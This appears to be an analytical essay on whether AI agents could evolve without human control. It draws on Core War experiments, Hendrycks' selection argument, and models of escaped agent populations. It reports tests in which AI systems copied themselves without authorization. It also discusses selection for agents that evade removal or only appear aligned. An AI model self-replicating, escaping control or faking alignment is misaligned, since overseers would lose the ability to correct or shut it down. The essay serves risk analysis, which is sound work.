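Unlike Tierra and Avida, which rely on random mutation, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to mutate programs that fight for survival. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a programming game from 1984. They share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or kill one by placing a fatal instruction in its path. Some warriors scatter such instructions widely, some copy themselves all over the memory, and others search for an opponent before attacking. Warriors can run only inside the Core War simulator.

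At each time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness equally. Warrior i's total is

F(i) = Σ (N/T) · Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ)

Here N is the number of warriors, T is the number of time steps, and A(τ) is 1 if a warrior is alive at step τ and 0 if it is dead. The outer sum covers all time steps. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

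In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 iterations per opponent. A warrior the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. The best of eight attempts against each opponent beat 22.1%. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones, or 96.3% counting ties. But they were specialists, and each beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

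In the main experiment, the environment changed in response to the search, because each round evolved a new champion that had to fight all the previous champions at once. Across 96 runs, later champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used as opponents. Champions from different runs also performed increasingly alike against these warriors, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence in performance was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

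When each new warrior faced only the latest champion, the runs often produced cycles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Testing each new warrior against as many as ten earlier champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. An uncontrolled population might produce them more often, because a strategy that has died out no longer puts pressure on the surviving ones.

Digital Red Queen combines both kinds of fitness. Warriors are scored on survival, but the researchers' program picks the winners and copies them into the next round. A losing warrior does not harm the population, and old champions don't have to keep themselves alive. The experiment therefore shows that language models can adapt programs to changing opponents, but it doesn't test whether a population of such programs could sustain itself.

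### The argument for uncontrolled evolution

The argument from these systems to uncontrolled agents has four premises:

1. Copies of agents differ from one another.
2. Their copies inherit some of these differences.
3. Some inherited differences affect how many lasting copies an agent leaves.
4. The population lasts for enough generations.

If all four hold, traits that help agents last and multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone wants them.

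Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the strongest case. The first three premises are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and none of them involves genes. Hendrycks expects variation because companies, armies and individuals will adapt agents to different purposes. Inheritance requires only that new agents resemble earlier ones. He expects useful agents to spread faster, along with agents that only seem useful or are hard to switch off. On the fourth premise, he argues that generations matter more than years, and that AI could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

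Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He applies this to commercial competition as well as to escaped agents. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry objects that commercial competition is a form of breeding. People still decide which systems to copy, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they mostly choose obedient ones. Boudry sees Tierra as the real example of blind selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, however, Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

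In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this situation is closer than Boudry does. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems did so without authorization. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

These tests are evidence mainly for the second premise, since a copied agent keeps its files. They are weaker evidence for the others, because exact copies do not vary and a copy that runs in a test may not last once someone tries to remove it. Laboratory searches are good evidence that agents' files can vary and that offspring inherit the changes, but they measure differences in scores. Cadotte points out that evidence of autonomous evolution in a deployed population would have to show that inherited differences affect which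 lineages leave descendants. None of the experiments described here shows this for AI agents outside a laboratory.

### Accurate copying

One objection to the first premise is that computers normally copy files without errors. At Avida's mutation rate, about 43% of offspring would be exact copies if mutations occurred independently. For ordinary software the figure is close to 100%, so a population of self-copying agents might stay the same. Variation would have to come from agents that edit their own prompts and code, or from people who modify the agents.

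Accurate copying helps preserve the results of variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their successors and never return to an earlier design. Fitness need not rise in this model, because each program could design a worse one. But it converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a line of exact copies. These copies preserve a design as an archive would, provided the line can sustain itself. People decide how much computation each program gets in the model, but the mathematics does not depend on who decides.

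### Planning in place of selection

Agents that can plan may not need selection to change. They could foresee that an edit will help and make it in every copy, without waiting for the worse variants to disappear. Harris uses the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, which separates the two processes:

change in average trait = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is an agent's trait, f is the number of copies it leaves, f̄ is the average of f, and z′ is the average trait of its copies. The first term measures selection. The second measures the changes parents make in their offspring, averaged with more weight on parents that leave more copies.

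Suppose half the agents in a population check each new copy they make for faults. Agents that check leave 1.2 copies on average, and the others leave 0.8. Selection alone raises the share of checkers from 50% to 60%. If the other agents also plan ahead and add the check to a quarter of their copies, the share reaches 70%, so planning and selection each contribute 10 percentage points.

Lo and Zhao compare how quickly these processes adapt when the environment changes. Natural selection can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Learning that passes to offspring removes this delay. Agents that also generate and test several variants adapt fastest, as long as they learn effectively. Planning therefore makes selection less necessary, but it also means a population could change sooner than the biological comparison suggests.

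Planned changes help survival only if the agents aim at survival or at something closely related. Lo and Zhao show that when agents judge their variants by the wrong target, they reach that target faster the more they search. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. A coding agent that improved its benchmark score would not necessarily last longer. Scaffold searches have also shown little evidence of accurate planning so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits fixed the failures that prompted them no more often than they fixed other failures.

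### The cost of testing

Most scaffold searches use more computation to test variants than to make them. Uncontrolled agents would have to find the computation for such tests themselves or rely on survival as the test, which is noisy. Suppose each agent of a new variant leaves 1.1 lasting copies on average, compared with 1.0 for its rivals, and the actual number varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution). The line descended from a single agent of the new variant then has an 82% chance of dying out despite its advantage.

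If the variant becomes established, it needs about 48 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. At eight hours per generation, roughly what the Darwin Gödel Machine took to make and test a child agent, that is 16 days. But if the variant's advantage is that it escapes a monthly search for rogue agents, the same growth would take about four years. Selection can't favor helpful changes faster than the environment tests them, even though software can, as Hendrycks says, change thousands of times an hour.

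Agents might avoid some of this testing by predicting results. Kumar and colleagues used a warrior's code alone to predict how widely it would succeed, and their predictions accounted for 46% of the variation. To build the predictor, however, they needed results from a great many simulated battles.

### Models that others train

An evolving scaffold still depends on a model that someone else trained. If the agents reach it through a company's online service, the company can close their accounts or withdraw the model, which could end many lineages at once. Agents that run a downloadable model avoid this risk, but every copy needs hardware that can run the model. As in laboratory searches, the model would also limit what any scaffold could achieve. Unless the agents could train models, major improvements would have to wait for a developer to release a better one.

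This dependence also affects which traits selection can favour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed model gains no evolutionary advantage from deceiving people, because its success at deception doesn't determine how many copies of it will exist. This is a good argument about a model whose developer controls its release, but it would not apply to a scaffold that copied itself, if scaffolds that deceived people survived longer.

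### When people fight back

People would try to remove uncontrolled agents, and this would also affect which variants survived. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which summarises an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, compares the effect to antibiotic resistance. Imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps agents escape it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this possibility mathematically. One type of AI gives up some growth to copy itself outside the channels that people control, and another gives up some to appear aligned. In the simplest case, selection favours whichever type grows fastest after subtracting these losses and any penalties. Stricter control can therefore favour genuine alignment, but it can also favour evasion if evading control slows growth only slightly.

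Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one against computer viruses, which have not caused a catastrophe in decades. That precedent is somewhat reassuring about defenders, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can redesign themselves, because people write most new viruses.

Removing agents faster than they copy themselves would also keep their lineages short. Cadotte models an escaped population as

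U(t + 1) = b · U(t) + F

where U is its expected size, b is the average number of successors each escaped agent leaves, and F is the number of new escapes per generation. If b is 0.9 and two agents escape in each generation, the population settles at 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 20. It never disappears, but at most about one in 200 escaped agents would still have any living descendants after 50 generations, so few lineages would last long enough to accumulate many changes. Traits could still build up in the source population and escape with each new agent.

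Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable line between breeding and uncontrolled evolution. An obvious candidate is b, the number of successors per agent, because a lineage dies out if b stays below one. But Cadotte shows that measuring each lineage separately can be misleading. Suppose there are two lineages, and each agent leaves 0.5 successors of its own kind and helps the other lineage produce 0.8 more. Either lineage would die out alone, but together, in equal numbers, they grow by 30% per generation.
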